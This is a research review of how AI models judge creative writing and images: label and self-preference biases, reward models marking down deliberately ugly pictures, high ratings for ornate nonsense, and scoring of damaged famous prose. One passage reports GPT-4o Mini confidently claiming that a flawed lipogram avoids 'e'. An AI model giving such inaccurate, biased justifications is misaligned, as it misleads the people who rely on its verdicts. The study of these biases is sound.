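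Part of the 34.3 points may come from Queneau's fame. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Judges who know that Queneau invented these exercises have some reason to trust his version of each style. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the model test with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". They describe the result as comparable, but the effect fell by about a third, to 23.1 points (62.7% minus 39.6%). It was 19.6 points when the machine label mentioned "an award-winning AI". Most of the bias remains without a famous name. Nobody repeated the test on people with the plain labels, so we don't know whether models would still be two and a half times as sensitive as people.

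The labels mattered most when the models were closely split without them. In twelve of the thirty styles, the models chose the machine passage 30% to 70% of the time without labels, and swapping the labels changed the share choosing it by an average of 48 points. In another twelve, more than 80% of their unlabeled choices went the same way, and swapping the labels changed the share by an average of 16 points. For example, the models never chose GPT-4's version of "Hesitation" without labels, and swapping the labels made almost no difference. For Cockney, they had split 59 to 41, and the share choosing GPT-4's version rose from 23% under the true label to 90% under the false one.

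A label can even affect how strictly a model applies a clear rule. One exercise is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". Queneau's passage obeys the rule in Wright's translation, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose the faulty passage 29% of the time when it was labeled as GPT-4's and 64% when it was labeled as Queneau's. People chose it less often under the false label than under the true one (18% versus 39%), although only about thirty people judged each version. GPT-4o Mini defended the faulty passage as avoiding "e" throughout. Models' written reasons are therefore a poor safeguard against bias, since a biased model can confidently justify either verdict.

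Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this deference from people. The models' training text may often mention AI writing alongside criticism of it, and later training rewards them for answers that people prefer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The models may also have taken the labels as information the user wanted them to consider. A critic asked to compare two passages might likewise take it as a hint if told that one was by a computer.

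### Why the models were even without labels

The 49.4% figure seems to contradict the story experiment, where the judge clearly preferred machine text without any labels. That judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was also one of the thirteen models in the other study. The results most likely differ because Tutone and colleagues asked how good each story was, while Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a style.

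Smooth, predictable prose may help a story look good, but it doesn't help if the task is to sound hesitant. The 49.4% is also an average of strong preferences about particular passages, which happened to balance out across the thirty styles. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 95% of the time for "Logical analysis", 92% for "Haiku", 5% for "Onomatopoeia" and never for "Hesitation".

The writers also differed. Queneau was an accomplished stylist, the Reddit writers were mostly unknown amateurs, and GPT-4 was a much older model than those that wrote the 200 stories. In the follow-up, which included some newer models, the unlabelled share rose to 54.5%, a small preference for machine text. To measure how much the choice of question matters, researchers would need to ask the same judges about the same pairs twice, once about style and once about quality.

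### Labels and current models

Popov tested newer judges with a subtler label. He put a human's or a model's name, such as Sergey or ChatGPT, in the filenames of otherwise identical documents and asked for a score out of 10 for writing quality. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the 90 texts by models .11 points higher with human names than with model names. The difference was .12 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and .13 for Gemini 4 Argon. The results were less consistent on four texts that Popov had written, and Claude slightly preferred the versions with a model's name.

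A tenth of a point sounds trivial next to a swing of 34 percentage points, but it can still decide a close contest. If two works are equally good and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, a label worth d points puts its work ahead with probability

P = Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored the same document under the same label many times, its scores had a standard deviation of about .15. With d = .11, P is about .70, so the human name wins 70% of the time instead of 50%. Averaging ten scores for each work makes this worse, since it removes only random error, and P rises to about .95. These are rough figures that assume the scores vary as much on the machine texts as on Popov's own. The bias would matter much less between works of clearly different quality.

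The effects on individual texts can also be larger than these small averages. Gemini 4 Argon scored Popov's own documents about .05 points lower on average when they were attributed to "Chen" rather than "Sergey", but it scored one of them .24 higher under Chen's name and another .35 lower. For Claude, more than 80% of the variation due to labels depended on the particular text. An organiser therefore couldn't remove the bias by adding the same correction to every entry.

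The way the judge receives a document can also matter. Claude scored one document .69 points higher when it was labelled with Claude's name than when it was unlabelled if the text and filename were part of the prompt, but .28 points lower if Popov uploaded a file through a different system. This was a single document, but it suggests that organisers should test a judge in the system they plan to use. The tests also covered mostly non-fiction, so we can't assume that the effects are equally small for poems and stories.

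All ten judges tested by Chae and colleagues gave higher scores to texts labelled as their own than to texts labelled as another model's. Six of them raised their scores for the first label and lowered them for the second. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for texts with another model's name, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for texts with its own. If contest entrants declare which model helped them, a model judging the contest could therefore favour those who used that same model.

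### Blind and open contests

Removing authors' names from everything the judge receives, including filenames and title pages, eliminates attribution bias but not the preference for machine text. Suppose readers would find 90 human entries and 10 machine entries equally good, but the judge picks the machine entry in 80% of mixed pairs. If the judge compares every entry with every other, the human entries win 47% of their comparisons on average and the machine entries win 77%. The machine entries would then take far more than 10% of the top places.

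If the contest is only for human work and everyone obeys the rule, this preference does much less harm. Among the human stories, though, predictable wording was linked to higher scores, which suggests the preference could still help people whose prose resembles a model's. If machine entries are welcome, the organiser could rank them separately, because a single ranking by a model judge would be weak evidence of whether they were better than the human entries.

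An open contest, where the judge sees who made each entry, adds attribution bias. This bias doesn't simply cancel the preference for machine text, because the sizes of both effects vary with the judge, the question and the work. Labels matter most when entries are close, as they often are near the cutoff for a prize. Names can also affect the verdict in other ways, such as when a judge recognizes a famous author.

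Showing the judge who made each entry also gives entrants a reason to hide their use of a model. In the Queneau experiment, the models chose GPT-4's passages 30% of the time when the label was accurate and 64% when it credited a human author. An entrant who secretly uses a model could benefit from both the judge's bias toward machine prose and the human name on the entry. An entrant who admits it loses the second advantage and may also be marked down. Organizers who want honest declarations should collect them separately and keep them from the judge.

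The texts in these experiments came entirely from people or entirely from models, but many real entries will be harder to classify. A writer might draft a story alone and have a model tidy the sentences. If the judge favors machine-written stories because they are polished, that light editing could give the story much of the same advantage, and the writer could still truthfully claim to be the author.

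## How do models treat works that break with convention?

Whether a work counts as unconventional depends on its genre and when it was made. A film review written as a short story is unusual, even though short stories are a common form. The date matters because successful experiments often become conventions.

A judge can make two errors with unconventional work: marking down a departure that succeeds and praising one that fails. A judge that always likes or always dislikes strange work will make one of these errors. A full test therefore needs successful and failed departures, but few studies include both.

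Some image reward models clearly give lower scores to pictures that are ugly or gloomy on purpose. The evidence on writing is thinner and doesn't show a general bias against unusual work.

### Why trouble is likely

Model judges learn from typical works and average preferences, and both could lead them to underrate unusual works. Suppose ten people score two paintings out of 10. All ten give a pleasant landscape a 6, while three give an abstract painting a 9 and seven give it a 3. The abstract painting averages 4.8, so a model that predicted average scores perfectly would rank it below the landscape, even though three people scored it higher than anyone scored the landscape.

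Training on pairwise choices has a similar effect. Many reward models learn a score r for each work by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If 30% of people choose an abstract painting over a landscape, its score is .85 below the landscape's, because log(.3/.7) = −.85. The gap would be the same if those people had only slightly preferred it, since a choice doesn't record how strongly anyone felt.

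Developers may also remove disagreement before training begins. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of HPSv3, a reward model for images. Raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to take part, and the developers trained only on pairs where agreement among raters exceeded 95% confidence. This discards the cases where unconventional tastes would most likely appear.

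Because unusual works are rare in training data, models are also likely to judge them less accurately, but they could err by being either too harsh or too generous. One reason to expect generosity is that language models are trained on a lot of criticism that praises experimental art. Only experiments can show which effect is strongest.

### Deliberately ugly pictures

Guo and colleagues tested image judges on pictures that deliberately break the usual rules of attractiveness, often called anti-aesthetic. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities people normally dislike, such as bad lighting or negative emotion. Image generators then made one picture from each ordinary caption and another from its rewritten version. Each judge saw the rewritten caption and chose the picture it considered the better match.

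| Judge | Type | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | Matches pictures to text | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | Matches pictures to text | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | General model | 85.3% |
| PickScore | Reward model | 85.1% |
| HPS | Reward model | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 76.2% |
| MPS | Reward model | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Reward model | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Reward model | 38.1% |

HPSv3 usually chose the conventional picture even though the request was for something else. The two matching models did best, and several of the reward models are versions of them that developers trained further on human preferences. The requests therefore weren't too hard to understand, and the preference training most likely caused the reward models' lower scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) similarly concludes that a bias towards attractive faces seems to appear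 only after preference training. The bias was weaker in ImageReward, whose raters were least encouraged to follow their personal taste.

A larger model, Qwen3-VL, set the correct answers, and its choices agreed well with people's (a weighted kappa of .80). But the statistics reported for most of the judges imply that the anti-aesthetic picture was correct at least about 90% of the time, so a judge that always chose it would have done very well. Although the test can show that HPSv3 marks down successful departures from convention, it doesn't tell us whether GPT-5-Chat would also praise failed ones.

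The bias extends to negative emotions. The researchers generated pictures expressing happiness and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness. When the request described the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching picture 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP chose correctly 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. Sadness is common in traditional art, so a judge with this bias would also mark down a lot of conventional work.

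The researchers found a similar preference with 2,928 real photographs that used effects such as deliberate blur or film grain. For each photograph, they generated a clean picture of the same subject and had HPSv3 score both against a request for the original effect. The clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Part of this gap could be a preference for generated pictures over photographs. The gap remained large with image generators that have a less polished look, but that doesn't completely rule out this explanation.

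HPSv3 also gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of only 5.86, which would rank them tenth of twelve on its own leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. These scores are weaker evidence about how models treat unconventional work. The low-scoring paintings included realistic ones as well as abstract ones, so HPSv3 may be unreliable for paintings in general.

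Training an image generator on biased scores can affect the pictures it makes. Developers trained DanceFlux partly on HPSv2.1's scores. When it was prompted for an anti-aesthetic picture, about 64% of the time the result had no more of the requested qualities than its ordinary picture.

### Which paintings score well?

Styles of painting are easier to compare in an audit of an older image judge, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training pictures for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. The shares below are based on their counts of works that scored at least 6. The typical realist painting scored 5.87.

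| Style | Works | Share scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 10,733 | 39% |
| Romanticism | 7,019 | 39% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 38% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 9% |
| Pop art | 1,483 | 2% |
| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 0.3% |

None of the 4,968 works catalogued as abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. All 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, scored that high, but only 65 of Picasso's 762 did.

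The predictor seems to give lower scores to styles that viewers find unusual now, rather than to every style that was once radical. Critics ridiculed the early Impressionist exhibitions in the 1870s, but the style is now familiar and popular, and the predictor scores it about as highly as realism. A judge like this would be least useful for finding the next movement, because that requires recognising merit before most people do.

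The audit has no human scores for the same paintings, so it can't show how many of the low scores are mistakes. The people whose ratings trained the predictor were mostly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. If these raters would also rank Cortès above Picasso, the predictor accurately reflects their taste, though not that of museum curators.

### Unusual essays

The contest essays are the best evidence on unusual writing by people, and they don't show the same penalty. Philosophy bear analysed the 57 essays by *formal risk*, meaning how far an essay departs from the conventions of a review. An essay written as a short story would score 8 or 9 out of 10, and one in elaborate verse in the invented language Lojban would score 10.

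Claude Haiku's and Claude Opus's scores were substantially more spread out for the formally risky essays than for the others, but not lower on average. The models seem to have marked an experiment up or down depending on whether they judged it successful. Readers' scores for the risky essays were also more spread out, but by less, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The difference between readers and models wasn't significant either.

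A wider spread of scores can help unusual work in a contest. Suppose two groups of essays have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 1 for the ordinary essays and 1.5 for the risky ones. A cutoff that admits the top 5% of ordinary essays will admit about 14% of the risky ones. Just as many risky essays will end up at the bottom, but an organiser who reads only the top of the ranking will still see plenty of risky work. This is useful only if the model ranks the right risky essays highly, and the analysis doesn't report how well models and readers agreed about the risky essays alone.

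Opus also tended to rank essays higher, relative to Haiku's rankings, the more formally risky they were (a correlation of .45). The correlation was .55 for odd conceits, such as reviewing a religion as if it were a consumer product. With 57 essays, the 95% intervals are about .21 to .64 and .34 to .71, so both relationships are probably real but could be much weaker than these estimates.

Haiku was roughly neutral about formal risk, while Opus favored it. Readers were closer to Haiku on form, so Opus rated formal experiments more generously than they did. On odd conceits, readers were moderately closer to Opus. Philosophy bear suggests that Opus may understand formal play better, or may have been trained on so much text that it encounters novelty less often and rewards it more. Either explanation would fit these results.

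These findings are exploratory. The idea came from the blogger's own entry, a review of a living friend's soul, which Opus ranked just inside the top third and Haiku near the bottom quarter. The sample included that entry, which may have raised the correlations slightly. Claude Sonnet rated how odd the conceits were, so the .55 depends on one model's ratings.

Other evidence suggests that models differ in taste. *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories* (2025) found statistically distinguishable patterns in how different models evaluated the same ten stories. Which model a contest uses as its judge could therefore greatly affect how its more unconventional entries fare.

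Difficult essays didn't do badly either. Sonnet rated how intellectually demanding each essay was, and the least demanding quarter did poorly with both models and readers. But no essay scored above the low fifties out of 100 on this scale, so the sample may have contained few very difficult essays.

### Original and coherent at once

A successful experimental work has to be coherent as well as original. Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, score 150 human plots and 150 machine plots for logic and originality. Only 3 of the human plots and none of the machine plots scored at least 4 out of 5 on both. The paper labels all the human plots creative and all the machine plots uncreative, so the model's judgments matched the labels 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

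All of its errors were failures to recognise plots that counted as creative. But the strict cutoff makes the judge look worse than it is. Its average scores were 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for machine ones, with standard deviations of .76 and .55. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a random human plot would outscore a random machine plot with probability

Φ((2.69 − 2.02) / √(.76² + .55²)) = .76.

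Annotators compared 100 such pairs and found the human plot more creative in 88. The judge therefore detected much of the difference that people noticed. This is only indirect evidence about unconventional work, because a plot can be creative without breaking any convention.

The researchers also asked directly about convention, in a test about practical problems instead of art. The judge read solutions that used everyday objects in normal or unusual ways. When the question changed from whether a solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional", the judge contradicted itself on about 20% of the solutions. Some of these contradictions could be random, because the judge often changed its answer when asked the same question again. But the new wording also shifted its overall preference, which random error wouldn't explain. Anyone who asks a model whether a work is unconventional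 should therefore ask the question both ways.

### Persian literary texts

Conventions differ between literatures, so a model that learned mostly from English might not recognise what is fresh in another language. Two studies tested models on the same 200 short Persian texts about love, longing, friendship, hope and despair, so their results aren't independent. Ordinary Persian speakers wrote half and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. One reads, in translation, "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes".

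Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared the average ratings of five people with those of seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the models' average rank correlations with the people's ratings.

| Quality | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | .40 | .40 |
| Elaboration | .35 | .33 |
| Fluency | .30 | .36 |
| Creativity | .34 | .20 |
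| Emotion | .20 | .09 |
| Attractiveness | .07 | .07 |

The models' originality scores had a correlation of .40 with people's, but their attractiveness scores had almost none. People tended to find the original texts attractive, with a correlation of .56 between the two ratings. If the models had just repeated their originality scores when asked about attractiveness, the expected correlation with people's attractiveness ratings would have been about .40 × .56 = .22, three times the actual figure. This assumes that the models' originality scores relate to attractiveness only through originality. The models may have associated attractiveness with familiar poetic phrasing, but the study didn't test this.

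A simple formula correlated at .45 with people's originality ratings, about as well as the models did. It multiplies a text's perplexity by how much its meaning differs from that of other texts on the same theme. Unexpected wording therefore seems to be at least part of what these readers meant by originality. In the study of 200 unlabelled stories, however, the judge gave lower originality scores to stories with less predictable wording, and its agreement with readers on surprise was close to zero.

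The phrasing of the question affected scores in Persian too. After Modarres and colleagues paraphrased it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new fluency scores correlated at only .33 with its old ones. DeepSeek-V3's originality scores were more stable, at .64.

The earlier study, *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, found closer agreement on originality. On the human texts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the average of two annotators at .64 and .65, where 1 would mean identical scores, and the annotators agreed with each other at .67. But one of the three originality questions was whether the text contained a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole, so a text could earn marks for originality by using devices that are common in Persian literature.

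GPT-4o did much worse on fluency, which this study defined as correct and natural Persian. Its agreement with the annotators on the human texts was -.26, while the annotators agreed with each other at .42. It may have scored informal writing as bad writing. If so, it would also have trouble judging fiction in dialect.

These results suggest that models can recognise some of the clichés of another literature. The texts are very short and keep to common themes, so the results don't show how a model would treat a writer who rejected Persian literary tradition.

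### People also resist the unfamiliar

A model that gives unusual work low scores may be accurately predicting how its human raters would score it. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary readers can strongly resist difficult poetry. They cut published Czech poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. 126 Czech speakers rated either the poet's own next stanza or the generated one, without knowing which it was. Some of the poems were modern, mostly in free verse, and others were nonsense poems by three well-known Czech writers.

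The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were:

| Rating | Modern, by poets | Modern, by GPT-4.5 | Nonsense, by poets | Nonsense, by GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 1.61 | 2.49 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Imaginative | 1.78 | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.10 |
| Playful | 1.64 | 1.86 | 2.56 | 2.40 |
| Rhymes | 0.31 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.54 |

Readers thought the poets' modern stanzas made about as little sense as the nonsense poems and were less imaginative than the machine versions, which were often more conventional. One modern free-verse poem describes two old acquaintances meeting in a jellyfish museum and alludes to war. GPT-4.5 continued it in rhyme, with romantic clichés about time stopping when two people's eyes meet.

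The readers rated the poets' nonsense verse as imaginative, even though some of it was almost entirely invented words, so they didn't object to all strangeness. Perhaps they knew how to read it because playful, rhyming verse is familiar from childhood. Free verse with an indirect meaning is less familiar to people who seldom read poetry, and 62% of the participants read poetry rarely or never.

The design may have disadvantaged the modern poems, because a stanza from the middle can depend on lines the reader hasn't seen. GPT-4.5 also wrote its stanzas to follow those lines, but a clichéd stanza is easier to understand alone.

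Marklová and colleagues didn't ask a model to rate the poems, so we don't know whether one would have rated them more favorably. Earlier experiments suggest that the answer depends on the model and the material. Model judges and non-experts both gave lower ratings to the more unusual five-sentence stories, but on the 90 English poems the models' ratings were closer to those of the magazine editors than to those of ordinary readers. Models therefore don't always favor convention as much as general readers do, and a model that matches those readers' ratings perfectly could give low ratings to work that experts admire.

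### The strangest works are missing

Haverals and Martin's study of Queneau's *Exercises in Style* comes closest to a test on experimental fiction, but it left out the most experimental exercises, which rearrange the text until it is very hard to understand. This was sensible in a study of author labels, since readers had to be able to compare the passages. However, the results provide little evidence about how models treat writing that can't be understood in the ordinary way.

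The exercises still included some odd ones, such as "Onomatopoeia", but the question named the style, which gave the models the writer's intended departure from convention. An editor reading a strange manuscript has to infer that intention, and a model judging open submissions would too.

No study seems to have tested model judges on other kinds of unconventional work, such as outsider art, although such a test may exist. Outsider art is made by self-taught artists with little connection to the art world. Testing models on it would be useful because it often lacks the usual signs of training and technique, so a judge that relies on polish would probably do badly.

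Famous experimental works are also hard to use as tests because a model may have read that they are masterpieces. If it praises a page of *Finnegans Wake*, it could be repeating the critics. New, unpublished works would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask experienced readers of experimental work to rate them, keep both the successes and the failures, and check whether a model can tell them apart. They should also keep the works that divide the readers, since averaging the ratings would hide a piece that a few of them loved.

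## Can nonsense pass as good literature?

OpenAI's recent models can give high marks to ornate prose that means almost nothing, according to experiments by Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. The size of the effect is unclear because the press report of his work gives no scores. Another study found that two other models gave good passages much lower marks after their style was damaged. Both results, though they seem to conflict, could occur if the models' marks depend heavily on how a sentence is built and little on whether it makes sense.

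### A man, rain and a surveillance camera

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP article published in The Star in March 2026, describes Heilig's experiments, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Heilig started with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He made them gradually more far-fetched by adding words from categories such as the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He asked the models many times to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. The models ranged from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time of the report.

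One of the most extreme versions began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". *Götterdämmerung* is Wagner's opera about the end of the gods, the eschaton is the end of the world, and a cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. A body can't bleed through a code, and nothing in the text suggests a figurative meaning. GPT rated this version highly. The models consistently gave nonsense higher marks, even in their reasoning mode. Length is unlikely to explain this, since the whole example has 17 words and the starting text has 14.

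The missing scores matter because the starting text is dull, and a sensible judge might give it a 2. A judge that gave the nonsense a 5 and a good paragraph a 9 would still be useful for choosing between manuscripts, but a judge that gave both a 9 would not. AFP's account suggests something closer to the second case but doesn't include a comparison with good prose.

The models may also have treated the nonsense as intentional, since asking for a literary rating implies that the text is meant as literature, and some real poems are just as strange. Czech readers found published nonsense verse imaginative. Preferring a bizarre line to a flat one isn't necessarily a mistake. A useful control would be to shuffle the words of the nonsense version and ask for a new rating. If the score stayed high, the model would be responding to the words alone, while a drop would show that the way they were arranged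 into sentences also affected the rating.

Charitable reading explains another of Heilig's findings less convincingly. When he added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate the argument, the nonsense could raise or lower the evaluation. A strange image doesn't improve an argument, and a careful reader would ignore it or object to it. But since the effect went both ways, nonsense doesn't seem to consistently raise evaluations outside literature.

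Heilig's result also complicates the idea that judges favour predictable text. In the study of 200 unlabelled stories, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave lower scores to stories with less predictable wording. A sentence about a bleeding corpus and a cryptographic hash is presumably very hard to predict, yet GPT rated it highly. The GPT models may reward different things than Llama does. Or judges may generally mark down unexpected wording but make an exception for words that sound literary, such as "void" and "prayers".

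Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed that GPT was calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment" and took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model could also have learned the phrases from his published work. Either way, anyone repeating the test needs new phrases, because a model that recognises the old ones may pass without having become a better judge.

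The Star mentions no tests of other developers' models, and OpenAI has released newer models since. There is some reason to expect differences between developers. *Claude and ChatGPT vs. a human annotator on "show, don't tell" features*, a self-published test, asked models to find a kind of figurative writing called "materialized metaphor" in 100 items. A human annotator found it in 9 items, Grok in none, Gemini in about 2, ChatGPT in 40 and Claude in 78. The human therefore saw no such metaphor in at least 69 of the items Claude picked. A judge that finds metaphors so easily might also find meaning in nonsense, but the test didn't include any. It is weak evidence about which model reads best, because it used a single annotator and its creator considers the definition partly to blame for the results.

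### Making good prose worse

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took the opposite approach and damaged famous prose. The passages came from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. Moëll wrote six worse versions of each passage, five that each damaged one feature and a sixth that combined all the changes.

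*Beloved* opens "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." Simplifying the vocabulary changed this to "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger." Removing Morrison's voice left a neutral statement that the house was haunted. The version with both changes began "The house was bad. It had bad feelings."

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored the passages out of 10 in five runs. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model from another developer, scored them once. The table shows the average points lost.

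| Change | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice made generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Plainer words barely changed either model's scores, but a generic voice and choppy sentences changed them a lot. DeepSeek R1 often praised precise vocabulary in its written reasoning, so its explanations were a poor guide to what affected its scores. QwQ's figures are less reliable. It took off more for a generic voice than for all the changes together, which makes little sense, though a connection error left it with only four of its five voice ratings.

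The averages depend heavily on individual passages. A generic voice lowered the Woolf passage's score by 5.7 points but the Orwell passage's by only 0.4, and without Woolf the average loss falls from 2.3 to 1.5. Simpler structure lowered the Fitzgerald passage's score by 6.2 points, and without it that average loss falls from 2.8 to 1.9. It is therefore uncertain which of the two changes lowers scores more. Structure and rhythm are also hard to separate, because Moëll damaged both by breaking up sentences.

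The paper reports very small p-values for every kind of damage, but it counts five runs on the same passage as five independent pieces of evidence. Repeat runs show whether the model is consistent, not whether other passages would give the same result. With only five passages, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Moëll used can't produce a one-sided p-value below 1/32 (about .03), even if every passage loses points. The large losses are probably real for these passages, but five passages are too few to show how much voice or structure matters in general.

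Only the models rated the damaged versions, so their small penalty for vocabulary changes isn't clearly an error. A human editor might agree that swapping "venom" for "anger" does little harm and that chopping up Fitzgerald's sentences ruins them.

### Recognising famous books

A model that recognizes a passage by Toni Morrison may score her reputation rather than the writing. To see how often this could happen, Moëll looked at DeepSeek R1's reasoning on a separate set of 30 texts, five each from literature, prestige journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forums. The model named the author or the work for six texts. Four were from the five literary passages, and the other two were pieces by Orwell and the journalist Gay Talese.

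The model gave an average of 9.5 out of 10 to the four literary passages it named. It gave 8 to the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, which it didn't name. This fits the idea that fame raises scores, but the comparison depends on that one passage, and the model may have recognised it without saying so.

Moëll then wrote five pastiches, which imitated the styles of the five literary authors but had new characters and subjects. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the pastiches 7.8. The difference has two possible sources:

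gap in scores = gap in quality + effect of fame.

The test has no independent measure of how good the pastiches were, so it can't show how much of the 1.5-point gap is due to fame. If the pastiches deserved to score 1 point lower, fame would account for the remaining 0.5, but if they deserved to score 1.5 lower, it would account for none of the gap. Moëll acknowledges this and accepts that the pastiches were worse than the originals, as almost anyone's imitation of Morrison would be.

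The results for individual authors do little to show whether fame raised the scores. In the first run, the model didn't recognise Baldwin, and the Baldwin pastiche scored the same as the original, as we would expect if fame raised only the scores of authors the model recognised. But the Morrison pastiche also matched its original, even though the model had recognised her. A better test would compare the famous passages with little-known ones that experienced readers had judged equally good. Any remaining gap would be much stronger evidence that fame affects scores.

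Recognition could also have affected the test with damaged passages, in either direction. A model that recognizes *Beloved* might penalize plainer words less, which could explain why simpler vocabulary made so little difference. Or it might detect damage more easily by comparing the passage with the original it remembers. One of the model's comments on García Márquez was that "the essential narrative magic survives even crude simplification", which suggests that it recognized the passage as a simplified version of something. It wouldn't have that advantage with a new manuscript, so the test may overstate how well it would detect flat writing by an unknown author.

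The combined damage still lowered DeepSeek R1's scores by 5.6 points, so the scores depended on the text as well as on the model's recognition of the author.

### Why the two results can both be true

The results on vocabulary only appear to conflict, because the two studies didn't make opposite changes. Replacing unusual words with plain ones made little difference in Moëll's study, while adding unusual words seems to have made a large difference in Heilig's. The vocabulary version of *Beloved* lost little besides the rarer words, since "a baby's anger" keeps nearly the same strange image as "a baby's venom". Heilig's additions brought in new images and a darker mood, and changed the shape of the sentences.

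Heilig's starting text is three short, flat statements, much like Moëll's combined versions, which typically scored between 2 and 5. The nonsense version has a long sentence with a trailing clause and a very noticeable voice. In Moëll's study, removing structure and voice lowered scores the most. A judge that scores texts as DeepSeek R1 does could therefore prefer the nonsense without any particular preference for words like "eschaton". This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has run Moëll's test on the GPT-5 models or Heilig's on DeepSeek R1.

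Moëll also found that DeepSeek R1 valued signs of deliberate choice more than correctness. It gave news reports about 6 out of 10, although they were clear and accurate. The news reports also had the most complex language of the six kinds of text by standard readability formulas, so difficult prose alone didn't earn a high mark. "Photons whispering prayers", another phrase from Heilig's nonsense, looks deliberate, and a judge that rewards anything that looks deliberate could easily mistake a random combination of striking words for a bold artistic decision.

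None of Moëll's changes made a passage meaningless. Together, the two studies cover three of the four combinations of style and sense:

| | Makes sense | Makes little or no sense |
|---|---|---|
| Literary style | Moëll's original passages | Heilig's extreme versions |
| Plain style | Heilig's starting text, Moëll's combined versions | Not tested |

The untested combination, plain nonsense, would be something like "The man walked down the Tuesday. It was folding." To find out how much sense matters, researchers would need to have one judge score all four kinds of text, then compare sense with nonsense in each style. If the judge gave Morrison a 9 and ornate nonsense an 8, sense would add only one point in literary prose. If the scores were 9 and 4, Heilig's finding would mainly reflect the judge's low score for his starting text.

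The results so far make it hard to trust a high score for a short, ornate passage. They are weaker evidence about whole stories. A judge can read one obscure sentence charitably, but has many more chances to notice that a text doesn't make sense over several pages, where characters and events have to connect. Heilig's phrases were too short to test whether the GPT models would notice this in a longer text.

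### Do people have the same blind spot?

Henry Shevlin, who wasn't involved in the research, is associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. He told AFP that nonsense can short-circuit an AI's judgement, but he doubted that people are very different. He thinks almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots.

Research on people partly supports him. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate how profound they found sentences that computer programs assembled at random from impressive-sounding words. One was "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". It is grammatical, but no one meant anything by it. In the first experiment, about 280 students gave ten such sentences an average of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant "somewhat profound" and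 3 meant "fairly profound".

A later experiment in the same paper added ordinary factual statements and well-known motivational quotations. People rated the nonsense above the factual statements, much as GPT rated Heilig's nonsense highly. But they rated the motivational quotations higher still, so on average they could tell profound-sounding nonsense from sentences written to convey meaning. AFP doesn't report whether the GPT models can also tell nonsense from good prose. Until someone tests this, Shevlin's comparison is plausible but only partly supported.

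Thinking may also affect people and GPT differently. People who scored higher on tests of analytic thinking tended to rate the nonsense lower, whereas GPT still preferred nonsense with its reasoning mode on. These comparisons aren't quite the same, because the first is between different people and the second is between two settings of the same model. Still, reasoning doesn't appear to reliably stop GPT from preferring nonsense.

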